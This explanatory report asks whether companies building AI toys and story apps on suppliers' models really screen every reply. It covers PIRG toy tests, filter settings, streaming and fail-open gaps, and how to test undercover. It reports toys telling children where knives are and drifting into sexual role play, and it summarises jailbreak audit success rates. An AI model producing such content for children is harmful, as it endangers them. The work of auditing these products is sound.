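# Checking whether companies that build on AI models enforce the content safeguards they publish

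## How small companies build on other companies' AI models

Many apps and toys that talk with their users rely on an AI model that another company built. The maker of the app or toy (the deployer) pays a model supplier, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, for access to a large language model, a program that writes text in response to text. Some deployers have only a handful of staff, and some sell to families with small children. To reassure parents, they publish safeguards. For instance, a product page may promise that software checks every reply before a child sees or hears it. Outsiders have a hard time confirming such a promise, mostly because of how these products are built.

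In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of four AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One toy could not stay connected to the internet long enough to work. Of the other three, Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy, had the worst results. It ran by default on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. When a tester asked where to find knives in the house, the bear's reply named a kitchen drawer and a knife block on the countertop, and advised asking an adult for help. In short exchanges about sex or drugs, the replies tended to give a little information and then change the subject, but they became less restrained over conversations of ten minutes to an hour. After a tester brought up the word "kink", Kumma's replies listed varieties of it and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions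 they moved on to sexual role play that no tester had mentioned. OpenAI suspended FoloToy that month (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*).

FoloToy had promised hardly anything about safeguards, so it is hard to say that it broke its word. Murray and colleagues note that, unlike some of its competitors, it did not claim on its website to have put robust guardrails in place. It is also unclear what failed. Kumma's owners could switch to another model through a web page, and the bear explained step by step how to light a match while it was running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, so the problem was not limited to one supplier. The transcripts also don't show whether FoloToy had a filter, meaning software that scores a message or reply and then blocks it, changes it or lets it pass. The conversation would have been the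 same whether the bear had no filter or had one that checked every sentence and let these ones through.

### The path of one reply

The developer of Gramms, an app that reads personalised bedtime stories in a grandparent's cloned voice, described each step in producing a reply in eSchool News' *Building AI for kids* (2026). The process begins with what the family types in, such as the child's name, age and interests. The app then adds the deployer's instructions, called a system prompt, which go to the model with the request and which the user never sees. Gramms has separate instructions for each of three age bands. Those for ages three to five specify 200 to 400 words, one main character and no conflict that needs resolving. The instructions for every band forbid violence, frightening villains and romance.

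The app sends all this to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through an API, which lets one company's software use another's. When the model returns a draft, the app sends the full text to a moderation service, which checks it against a content policy for children before anyone in the family sees it. If the draft fails, the app requests another and shows only a message that it is generating a new story. If the draft passes, the app turns it into a narration script with pacing cues and emotional directions for the artificial voice. Gramms filters that script separately, because the cues can introduce a tone that the story lacked. A deployer that filtered only the story could truthfully say it had screened the story, even though the child would hear a slightly different text.

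Control over these steps, and sight of them, falls to different parties. The division in a typical product looks like this:

| Step | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | User | User, deployer, model supplier |
| Deployer's instructions | Deployer | Deployer, model supplier |
| Model's draft | Model supplier | Model supplier, deployer |
| Supplier's filter | Model supplier, sometimes with settings that the deployer chooses | Model supplier; the deployer sees the result |
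| Deployer's filter | Deployer | Deployer, and the filter's vendor if another company provides it |
| Delivered reply | Deployer | Deployer, user |

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each company in such a chain can usually see and control only the parts it manages, and that typically nobody observes all of them. The model supplier, for example, receives the child's message and writes the draft, but it cannot see what a separate filter then did to the draft or what the child finally heard. In children's products, the supplier may not even keep the draft. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells deployers not to process the personal data of children under 13 without first setting up zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store the requests and replies.

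### Layers of protection

A harmful reply has to get past as many as four layers of safeguards to reach a child. The first is the model's training, in which suppliers teach their models to decline certain requests. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, in a statement that Murray and colleagues quote, that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. This is consistent with the difference between Kumma's short and long sessions.

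The filter that the supplier runs on its own servers, if any, comes next. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes filters for its Gemini models in four categories (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content), each with a threshold that the deployer sets in the app's code. According to Google's *Safety settings*, these adjustable filters are off by default, while separate protections against content that endangers children are always on. Google may therefore block quite different content in two story apps that run on the same model, and a parent comparing the apps cannot see the settings.

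The deployer's instructions form a third layer. They take almost no effort to write, but they fail some of the time because a model's output is partly random. The developer of Gramms gives this as the reason for adding a filter, which is the fourth layer. On most product pages, "screening" refers to this filter. Of the four layers, it is the one an outsider is least likely to notice is missing. If training and instructions already keep nearly all stories harmless, nearly every family using the app will see no difference when the filter is off.

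An outsider sees only the last line of the table and has to guess the rest. A harmless story may be the first draft, or it may be a second attempt made after the filter rejected the first. Neumann and Singh note that someone who examines an application at the level of the whole system can observe outcomes but can't see how they came about. Design choices can make this harder, sometimes for good reasons. Gramms replaces rejected stories silently so that parents don't have to see the rejected material, but this also removes the only outward sign that a filter exists. Patchwork, a competing story app, leaves more of a trace. In *How we keep stories safe*, the company promises that when its check blocks a story, the family gets that part of its monthly allowance back. A refund is at least some evidence that a check took place, but it doesn't show whether the stories delivered without a refund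 were checked.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which model a product uses. Murray and colleagues found no mention of the model on the packaging or product page of Miko 3, another toy they tested. For toys made by a company called Curio, they had to read the fine print, which listed OpenAI and Perplexity AI among the companies that may receive a child's information.

### How suppliers pass on responsibility

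Suppliers' usage policies set rules for what deployers build. As Klyman explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, these policies become binding when the supplier writes them into its terms of service or licence. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit exposing minors to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, and a deployer that breaks the rules may lose access. OpenAI also required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it dropped the requirement and turned to monitoring for violations.

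Model providers mostly let deployers decide how to keep minors safe. OpenAI requires companies that serve minors to take "reasonable steps" to make the content safe and age-appropriate. These steps "may include" content filters, and the deployer is "solely responsible" for complying with the law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires products that serve minors to follow its guidelines for organisations serving minors. In those guidelines, Anthropic also lists content filtering as a possible measure, reasoning that deployers are best placed to know how people use their products. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, but it warns that such measures are not infallible. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* let developers decide which safety settings their use case needs.

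One fair argument for this arrangement is that a supplier with a very large number of customers cannot know that one of them makes bedtime stories for four-year-olds, and a filter strict enough for that app would ruin most others. Anthropic calls safety "a shared responsibility" in *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* and describes committed partners as a second line of defence. But a duty to take reasonable steps does not commit the deployer to any particular step. When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys built on its models, the company pointed to its policies, its tools for detecting harmful content and its own monitoring. Murray and colleagues remark that it was not clear whether deployers had to use those tools, or whether they did. They also found it odd that OpenAI allowed no users under 13 on its own models yet let toymakers sell products running on them for children as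 young as three.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to audit deployers that serve minors. But outsiders have historically learned little about enforcement. Klyman cites a 2023 survey by Stanford researchers in which only three of ten leading model developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

A deployer that promises parents a filter on every reply is promising something more specific than its supplier's rules spell out, and only the deployer has made that promise.

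### What deployers promise

The maker of the reading tutor Ello says on its *AI Safety* page, updated in April 2026, "What Ello says is filtered before the child ever hears it." For conversation, the explanation that follows is narrower and describes only blocking restricted words and phrases and then generating a safer response. The company says the stories and pictures that children create with the app also go through the moderation systems of OpenAI and Gemini.

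StoryBee, which makes a story app for ages 3 to 12, writes in *How we keep your child safe* that every story "passes through multiple safety checkpoints before it ever reaches your child". It also admits that the system has limits: "We'd be lying if we said our system is flawless." The company claims that it checks every story, but not that the checks catch everything.

Haivivi's *Is My Child Safe Talking to an AI?* (October 2025) advertises a three-layer filter meant to "strictly screen and control all content" from the talking toy BubblePal. BubblePal uses several large models, so the filter would have to cover the output of each.

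Some deployers promise results instead. bondu's *AI Child Safety* lists subjects that its toy will not discuss, including weapons, horror and politics. It mentions automated tests with hundreds of simulated scenarios but does not promise that each reply goes through a filter. Curio told PIRG's testers through its app that "our toys don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". A tester can refute a promise like that with one recorded conversation. PIRG arguably did so when Curio's toy rocket, with the user's age set to five, talked readily about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology. One conversation could not refute Ello's sentence about its filter in the same way, because a bad reply might have gone through the filter and passed.

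In *Building AI Toys for Families*, written after the Kumma affair, FoloToy states that it enforces its protections in its own cloud software, that users cannot modify them, and that its toys do not depend on any single model supplier by default. These claims may well be true, but a family that owns one of the toys has no way to confirm them.

### An example app, and who might check it

A hypothetical company, similar to several real ones, has six employees and sells a story app for children. The app sends each request, along with the company's instructions, to a model supplier and receives a draft reply. It is supposed to run the draft through a filter before showing it. The app delivers 200,000 replies a day, or a little over two per second on average. The company promises on its product page that it screens every reply.

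The six employees could not keep that promise by hand. If they all spent eight hours reading replies, at ten seconds each, they would get through 17,280, or less than 9 percent of the day's output. They rely on software to keep the promise, and even they know that it ran only by looking at its records.

Parents can look at the stories their own children receive. Researchers and consumer groups such as PIRG can pose as families and send the app as many requests as their budget allows, but like parents, they see only finished replies. An auditor can examine code and records if the company agrees, and the company usually pays the auditor. App stores, online marketplaces and the model supplier are gatekeepers, businesses that can refuse the company access to customers or to a model unless it answers their questions. Regulators can legally require answers. In the United States, the main regulator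 for children's products like these is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers.

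## What the claim "every output is screened" says

The example app's promise, "We screen every reply," contains several claims, and a company can meet some of them but not others. A parent, an auditor and a regulator could therefore each check the promise correctly and reach different answers.

### The parts of the claim

For the promise to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Every reply goes through the filter before the user gets it. The share of replies that do so is the app's coverage.
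2. The filter that runs is the one the company named, in the version and with the settings it described.
3. The app obeys the verdict, so a reply that fails does not reach the user.
4. All of this holds for the whole period in which the company makes the promise.

A company can screen every reply with a filter other than the one it advertised. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who claims to run a publicly available filter but carelessly or deliberately skips it, misconfigures it or substitutes a modified version.

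A filter's settings matter as much as the choice of filter. The filter described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* rates content as safe, low, medium or high severity, and customers can choose to block low and above, medium and above, or only high. Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content include references to fictional characters planning or committing suicide. A deployer that blocked only medium and high would let such a passage through, which may be fine in a tool for novelists but is clearly wrong for bedtime stories. The makers of both products could truthfully write that Microsoft's filter checks every story.

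The filter can also change without the deployer doing anything. Cloudflare's filtering service, Guardrails, currently uses Llama Guard 3 8B, a filter model made by Meta. According to the service's *Usage considerations*, Cloudflare may update that model.

The period measured also matters. Suppose the example app's filter fails for two hours one night and the app keeps running without it, so about 16,700 replies reach families unscreened. Coverage for the year is still above 99.97 percent, even though the claim that every output is screened was false that night.

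### What the claim leaves out

None of the four parts covers the catch rate, which is the share of bad replies that the filter stops when it runs. A company can truthfully say "We screen every reply" whether its filter stops half of the bad replies or nearly all of them. Many parents would probably be surprised by that, because they care about what their child will hear. Some companies encourage them to expect more. Haivivi describes its safety system as designed "to ensure every interaction is positive and age-appropriate". Patchwork acknowledges that "No automated check is perfect."

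Ello has changed its wording from a promise about results to a promise about a process. In November 2025 it told parents that its moderation "will prevent the agent from bringing up prohibited content", which a single recording could have disproved. In April 2026 it promised only to filter what the tutor says. The new wording is arguably more honest, since no filter stops everything, but outsiders will find it much harder to show that Ello has broken its promise.

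Screening can miss a large share of unsafe outputs. When Jin and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, it caught 54 percent of the unsafe items, and 41 percent of the items it flagged were safe. Children's stories might be easier or harder to judge, so these figures may not apply to a story app.

Vendors' accuracy figures can mislead too, because accuracy also counts correct verdicts on harmless content. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises "up to 88% accuracy" for its text and image filter. If 2 percent of replies are harmful, a program that passed everything would be 98 percent accurate but catch none of the harmful ones.

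The catch rate also depends on what counts as bad. Cloudflare's service checks replies for 13 hazards, including defamation, indiscriminate weapons and sexual content. None is for stories that are merely too frightening for a four-year-old. The developer of Gramms tries to prevent such stories with instructions to the model.

A company helps outsiders a good deal by naming its filter. Anyone can measure the catch rate of a publicly available filter without the company's cooperation, as Jin and colleagues did. But if a company promises only "an automated content check", as Patchwork does, outsiders don't know which filter to test.

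### Hard cases

In real products, it is often unclear whether a reply counts as screened. A workable definition is that the filter checked everything the user received, in the form they received it and before they received it, and that the app acted on the result.

Many apps stream replies, showing the text while the model is still writing it. Users wait less, but they see text before the full reply can be checked. NVIDIA's filter toolkit checks streamed replies in chunks, by default of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default is also to send each chunk to the user before the filter checks it. A child could read most of a 200-word story before the filter checked any of it. If the filter then rejects a chunk, the stream stops, but the child has already seen the words. An app built this way does not meet the definition,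 even though its filter processes the whole story.

Other vendors handle streaming differently:

- OpenAI's toolkit completes every check before it shows any output, unless the developer turns streaming on. In that case, OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* cautions, bad content "may briefly appear".
- AWS scans each chunk before sending it, but AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also offers a faster mode that sends chunks at once and scans them in the background.
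- TrueFoundry, which sells software that connects apps to models, does not apply its output filters to streamed replies at all.
- With Cloudflare, the result depends on which web address the app calls. At one address, Cloudflare holds the whole reply back until it has finished checking. At the other, it checks the streamed reply and logs the result, but delivers the reply regardless.

Two developers could therefore buy the same filter from Cloudflare and choose the same settings, but only one would keep the promise because their code uses different addresses.

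Screening can easily leave out voice and images. Microsoft does not apply its filter to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, so in a toy this would mostly affect what the child says. For replies, a deployer has to filter any text it adds for the artificial voice, as Gramms does with its narration script. Cloudflare checks the text of a reply, including the web address of a generated picture, but not the picture itself. An illustrated story app that relied on Cloudflare alone could truthfully claim to screen every story's text, but not every output.

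Filters also take time (about half a second per request in Cloudflare's case), and sometimes they are too slow or break down. An app "fails open" if it then lets the reply through unscreened. If Microsoft's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still succeeds, and the response includes the error message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this message, and a deployer whose code ignores it won't know that it has broken its promise to screen every output. When Cloudflare's filter doesn't respond, Cloudflare blocks the request if the deployer has set at least one hazard category to "block", but lets it through without evaluation if categories are set only to "flag".

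Some apps save money by reusing replies. Cloudflare can serve a stored reply instead of calling the model again, and NVIDIA's toolkit has a similar cache for repeated prompts. It seems fair to count a stored reply as screened if the current filter passed that exact text, but less fair if the company has since tightened the filter or if it stored the reply while the filter was down. A reply stored while the filter was down would show many families the same unscreened text.

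Backup models raise a different problem. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes widely used gateway software that lets a developer have requests rerouted to another model when one supplier rejects them on content-policy grounds. Suppliers may offer this themselves. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a documentation page from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that when the safety classifiers on one of Anthropic's Claude 5 models decline a request, Anthropic's servers can retry it on another Claude model. The promise still holds if the deployer runs its own filter on whatever comes back, but rerouting is a serious problem if the deployer was relying on the first supplier's filter. The deployer's own filter may also fail to handle the backup properly. For example, when Cloudflare cannot determine a model's type, it checks only the prompt, so the reply is not screened.

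A filter may check a reply in a language it doesn't support and return an unreliable verdict. Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters on eight as well, but only six languages are on both lists, and Polish is on neither. Microsoft says its service can work in other languages but that the quality might vary. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls the company's filters "ineffective with languages that aren't supported". A company could therefore screen every output, as it claims, and still give a Polish-speaking family almost no protection.

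Lastly, some filters label harmful content without blocking it. Microsoft offers approved customers an "annotate only" mode that works this way, and Cloudflare's "flag" setting does much the same. A deployer might choose such a mode for a good reason, such as measuring false alarms before it starts blocking stories. It could also truthfully say that it "checks" every reply, but it would not be screening them in the sense that a parent cares about, because harmful replies would still get through.

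### Three apps with the same results

A short formula shows how coverage and catch rate combine. Let q be the share of the model's raw replies that are bad, c the coverage and k the catch rate. The filter checks a share c of the bad replies and stops a share k of those, so it removes q × c × k. What remains is:

bad replies reaching users = q(1 − ck)

This assumes that the app replaces each stopped reply with a harmless one, and that bad replies are as likely as any others to go through the filter. Now take three apps that each deliver 200,000 replies a day:

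| App | Bad raw replies (q) | Coverage (c) | Catch rate (k) | Bad replies reaching users | Bad replies per day | Screens every reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully screened | 2% | 100% | 90% | 0.2% | 400 | Yes |
| Unfiltered | 0.2% | 0% | none | 0.2% | 400 | No |
| Leaky | 2% | 95% | 95% | 0.195% | 390 | No |

Families using these apps would have practically the same experience, but the claim "every output is screened" is true only of the fully screened app. The leaky app does slightly better, although 10,000 of its replies skip the filter every day. Of its 390 bad replies, 200 skipped the filter and 190 passed it.

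Whether the filter ran matters even if the children are equally safe on an ordinary day, because the apps would behave very differently if the underlying model got worse. Parents who chose an app because of its filter were paying for protection in that situation. Suppose that in long conversations, like the ones in which Kumma did so badly, 30 percent of the raw replies are bad in all three apps. If the filters work as well as before, about 3 percent of replies in the fully screened and leaky apps would be bad, compared with 30 percent in the unfiltered app.

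Unscreened replies may also be bad more often than screened ones. Suppose the filter in the fully screened app starts missing 1 percent of replies, or 2,000 a day, so that coverage falls to 99 percent. If 2 percent of those are bad, like the rest, the number of bad replies reaching users each day rises from 400 to 436. But the filter might time out mainly on long, rambling conversations, where bad replies are also most common. If half of the missed replies are bad, and the model still produces 4,000 bad replies a day in total, 1,300 reach users with the same 99 percent coverage.

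### From clean results to screened replies

Suppose a consumer group tries the example app, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the company keeps its promise. Spelled out, the reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. The testers found no bad reply among the ones they collected.
2. So the app delivers hardly any bad replies to anyone.
3. If the app delivers hardly any bad replies, a filter must be stopping them.
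4. If a filter is stopping them, it must run on every reply.
5. So the company screens every reply.

Generalising from the replies the testers received to the replies all users receive is risky but sometimes defensible. It depends on how many replies the testers collected, whether they talked to the app as children do, and whether they would recognise a bad reply. The next two steps are wrong even if the testers did everything well. A low rate of bad replies does not show that a filter exists, because the unfiltered app also delivers few of them; its model rarely writes them. The leaky app has a filter that stops most bad replies, but one reply in 20 never goes through it, so having a filter does not show that every reply is screened.

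Clean results don't even make the promise much more likely to be true. If testers collected 500 random replies from each of the three apps, the chance of finding no bad ones would be about 37 percent for both the fully screened app and the unfiltered one, and 38 percent for the leaky one. A clean result would therefore be very slightly more likely from an app that breaks its promise.

Nor does a bad reply show that the filter is missing: all 400 that the fully screened app delivers each day went through it.

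A promise about every reply is also easier to refute than to prove. One reply that demonstrably reached a user without going through the filter is enough to refute it. If the company had promised to use Microsoft's filter, Microsoft's error message in the records next to a reply that the app delivered would be sufficient evidence. Outsiders may sometimes get such evidence without records. If a sentence appears on the screen and the app then withdraws it, a filter probably judged it only after it was shown.

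However, a sample cannot prove that every output is screened. Even if testers could confirm that the filter ran on ten million of the example app's 73 million yearly replies, the company might have switched it off for some of the rest. Proof would require accounting for every reply, or a design in which no reply can leave the server without a verdict from the filter. Cloudflare's blocking mode is a partial step towards such a design, since it sends nothing when the filter doesn't respond.

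The company chose the word "every", so it can fairly be held to it, even if that may seem pedantic when the company has six people and the failure is one lost reply in 73 million. A regulator deciding whether the promise was deceptive would apply a legal test that considers more than literal truth. If the company finds the standard too strict, it can promise less, for instance that it screens at least 99.9 percent of replies and will announce any outage.

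### Four standards for evidence

Evidence that the filter ran should come from someone other than the company, which profits from a favorable answer. Ello reviewed more than 2,000 stories and images before it finished its Story Creation feature. The review was sensible and may be some evidence of quality, but it isn't independent, because Ello both conducted and reported it.

The evidence should also cover every reply in the period, including those from backup models and those sent during outages. Testers posing as parents can be entirely independent and still see far too few replies. A company's records can also be incomplete. If the leaky app delivers 200,000 replies a day but its filter logs only the 190,000 it checks, the log will have a verdict beside every entry, and only someone who knows the delivery total could tell that 10,000 replies are missing.

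Evidence about a filter needs to be tied to the live service because companies usually keep several copies of their software, some of them only for testing. An inspector who watches the filter block a violent story on a test copy learns only that the filter can work. To learn whether it protects families, the inspector needs evidence about the code and settings that produced the replies those families received. Ello's review has the same weakness, because it took place before the feature was finished and so can't show whether the filter ran on a particular story that a child made later.

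Finally, the evidence should be hard to stage. The example app's employees could turn the filter on only while an auditor is visiting, or apply it only to accounts they suspect belong to testers. This would be much harder if they could not tell which replies someone would later check, or if they had to hand over their records before finding out.

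## Testing an app undercover

In an undercover test, someone poses as an ordinary customer, uses the product and records the replies. Shops have long hired "mystery shoppers" to check on their own staff in the same way. A consumer group can do this without permission and examine the service that families actually use. The company can hardly stage anything if it doesn't know which customers are testers. But testers see only a tiny share of the replies, and only in their finished form.

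### Designing the test

Testers need to look like customers. For the example app, that means subscribing in the normal way, entering a child's name and age, and asking for two or three stories at bedtime instead of 900 in one morning. Researchers at Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested three toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). They set up child accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13 and talked to the toys aloud.

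Testing by voice turns up faults that typing would miss. NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), the New York edition of PIRG's 2025 findings, describes how the Miko 3 robot sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game for players of 17 and over. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot explained a taunting move from the game. This happened to several researchers, including when the user's age was set to 5.

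Before they start, testers should write down their prompts, how often they will use each one, and what will count as a bad reply. Otherwise they may keep going until the app produces something quotable, and nobody will be able to tell how many attempts that took. Each prompt needs several tries because the same question can get different answers. NYPIRG makes this point about its own results, calling them "simply a sample" of the replies. A fixed script finds only the problems that its writers imagined. Common Sense Media combined scripted scenarios with free play, which seems best because problems found in free play can be added to the script for the next round.

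Some of the conversations have to be long, because Kumma gave its worst responses only in long ones, where PIRG's researchers approached difficult subjects gradually. A long conversation reveals less if the product doesn't remember earlier prompts. Miko 3 normally kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so even in an hour-long session, it answered each prompt as if it were the first.

Testers should also try every route through the product that may run on different code. The example app might have separate code for stories and chat, voice and text, streamed and complete replies, each age band, and each language. Testers can reach all of these from outside. They can't reliably reach a backup model that runs only during an outage, though testing at busy hours improves the odds. A product can also change routes by itself. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann,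 2026) describes NBC News tests in which some toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning. Llama Guard 3 does not support Chinese, so a toy that relied on it could lose much of its protection mid-conversation.

The scorers should not know which app or route each reply came from. Two of them should score every reply separately, and the testers should report how often the two disagreed. It also helps to mix in passages from published children's books. If the scorers flag many of those, their standard is stricter than the one parents already accept.

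Finally, testers should test the app again without warning the company. They need to repeat some of the old prompts for a fair comparison and add new ones, because a company can easily block the few questions that appeared in the newspapers.

### What testers found in toys

PIRG has tested AI toys two years in a row. Its 2026 report covered seven toys, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two of them, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which is sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous things. The panda listed ten places to look for knives and gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Both toys' safeguards weakened as the conversations went on, as Kumma's had the year before.

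In 2025, a month after the Kumma affair, PIRG's researchers caught Alilo's bunny discussing sexual topics, as Landymore reported at the time in *Toys With Emotions*. An Alilo spokesperson then told NBC News that the company was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 the bunny gave advice on choosing safe words and told a researcher where to look for bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. PIRG wrote that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient".

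Kumma, on the other hand, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. FoloToy had stopped selling its toys for a while after the first test and promised an internal audit. The second test is good evidence that the bear's behaviour improved, but it doesn't show why. FoloToy may have added a filter, changed its instructions to the model or chosen a different model, and any of these could have caused the change.

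One result in the 2026 tests was much easier to interpret. The Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, has a "Minor Mode" that its maker says prevents it from taking new photos. It took photos of a researcher with the mode switched on, and a single photo was enough to show that the claim was false.

Companies also quote the tests they do well in. Miko told Newsweek that PIRG's 2026 report had named its guardrails the most consistent (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Miko may well deserve the praise, but guardrails can be consistent in a sample of conversations at almost any level of coverage.

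PIRG published examples, while Common Sense Media reported that its researchers judged 27 percent of the three toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role play. In a national poll by the same organisation, only 4 percent of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, while 33 percent were unsure.

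Common Sense Media takes the gap between 27 and 4 percent as a sign that the real rate is much higher than parents think. That is probably true, but the 27 percent is a share of replies and the 4 percent is a share of families. If 27 percent of everyday replies were unsuitable, a child who heard just ten would have a 96 percent chance of hearing at least one (1 − 0.73¹⁰), and nearly every family would have come across one within a day. Parents surely miss a lot, but it is hard to believe that they miss that much. More likely, scripted questions about sensitive topics, scored against a strict rubric, produce far more bad replies than ordinary play does. The 27 percent is therefore useful for comparing toys under the same test, but not for estimating how often children hear unsuitable replies.

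### How much depends on the model

Even in a well-designed test, the underlying model can matter more than anything the deployer does. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, a study for the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University in Canada, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four big chatbots with 420 attacks. Each attack was a conversation of several turns meant to draw out harmful content. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the API and the public website. Meta AI had no public API, so they tested only its website.

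Overall, 145 attacks succeeded (35 percent), but that average hides enormous differences:

| System | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% (the Haiku model) | low; the audit rates it good at refusing |
| Meta AI | not tested | 5% |

Haiku's 2 percent comes from one success in 60 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 9 percent, which is still far below 62 percent.

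Suppose two deployers build story apps, one on Haiku with no filter and the other on Gemini with a filter that checks every reply and stops 90 percent of the harmful ones. Under attacks like these, the unfiltered app would deliver harmful content about 2 percent of the time and the filtered app about 6 percent (62 percent × 0.1). A tester who ranked the apps by their replies would rate the unfiltered app as safer, even though it lacks the safeguard its deployer promised.

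The website tests also show how hard it is to tell whether a safeguard caused a result. Steel and colleagues could see that Meta AI did well because a classifier blocked harmful requests before the model could answer. ChatGPT's website did better than its API, but it served a different model from the one they had tested through the API, usually a smaller one and sometimes a more powerful one, so they could not separate the effect of the model from that of the added safeguards. This is even harder for someone testing a small deployer's app, because they often don't know which model it uses.

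### The objection that testers provoke bad replies

Toymakers can fairly object that a four-year-old wouldn't ask a teddy bear about bondage. PIRG's researchers conceded in 2025 that a child was unlikely to phrase questions the way they had. NBC News got Contixo's plush cat, advertised for children from age three, to describe massacres, and Tangermann mentions that it also defined gang rape, but few children that young would bring up either subject.

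Many of the failures happened without odd questions. Small children ask where things are, including knives and matches. Kumma brought up role play that no tester had mentioned, and Miko 3 brought up a shooting game because it misheard its name. Children also repeat words they have picked up from older siblings without knowing what they mean.

The wording of the promise matters too. A company that says it screens every reply has made no exception for replies to strange questions.

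Provoking the model also produces more evidence about the filter. A filter has nothing to block when the model's drafts are harmless, so testers who ask only for stories about rabbits learn almost nothing about it. Difficult prompts make the model write more bad drafts, each of which tests the filter. The objection to provocation is valid when testers present the results as the risk to an ordinary child. They can avoid that mistake by running two sets of prompts, one that imitates real families and one designed to trigger the filter, and never combining the results.

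### How many replies testers need

Say a consumer group collects 300 replies from the example app, using prompts like those of real families, and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all replies is bad, the chance that 300 independent replies are all clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

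The group can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of replies are bad. At 200,000 replies a day, there could still be nearly 2,000 bad ones.

Even this assumes that the replies are independent, but if one reply in a conversation is bad, the next probably will be too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of replies per conversation and r measures how alike those replies are. With ten conversations of 30 replies each and r = 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 replies give about as much information as 77 independent ones. The upper limit rises to roughly 4 percent, or almost 8,000 bad replies a day.

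Measuring coverage is much harder. Suppose that 2 percent of the model's drafts are bad (q = 2%) and the filter catches 90 percent of the bad ones it checks (k = 90%). By the formula q(1 − ck), where c is coverage, the share of bad replies reaching users is:

- with full coverage, p₀ = 0.02 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.20%
- with 95 percent coverage, p₁ = 0.02 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.29%

The testers have to tell 0.20 from 0.29 percent. Suppose they accept a 5 percent risk of wrongly accusing a company that screens everything (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of catching one with the gap (the power). The standard formula for a one-sided test, in which 1.645 and 0.842 are the matching cut-off points of the normal distribution, gives

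n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

= (0.0735 + 0.0453)² / 0.0009² ≈ 17,400

The testers therefore need about 17,400 probes, or individual test requests. They would expect about 35 bad replies from a company that screens everything and about 50 from one that leaves a twentieth unscreened, and would flag the company at around 45. To look like a family, each account would request three stories a night, so collecting the replies would take 193 accounts a month. Someone would then have to score all the stories.

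The task is far easier if the missing 5 percent is a single route that skips the filter, such as the chat mode or the Polish version. On that route, 2 percent of replies are bad instead of 0.2 percent. About 150 probes of the route are enough if testers flag it at two or more bad replies. A screened route would produce that many 3.7 percent of the time, and an unscreened one 80 percent. (With counts this small, the exact binomial distribution is more reliable than the formula above, which would give 113.) Three accounts could send the 150 probes in 17 nights. Testers should therefore list the routes first and probe each one, even though most customers never use most of them.

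Testing many routes raises the risk of a false alarm. If an app screens all 20 of its routes, there is a 53 percent chance that at least one will appear unscreened. Testers can therefore test any suspicious route again with 150 new probes and accuse the company only if the route fails both batches. This cuts the chance of a false accusation to about 3 percent across all 20 routes, but it would catch an unscreened route only 65 percent of the time.

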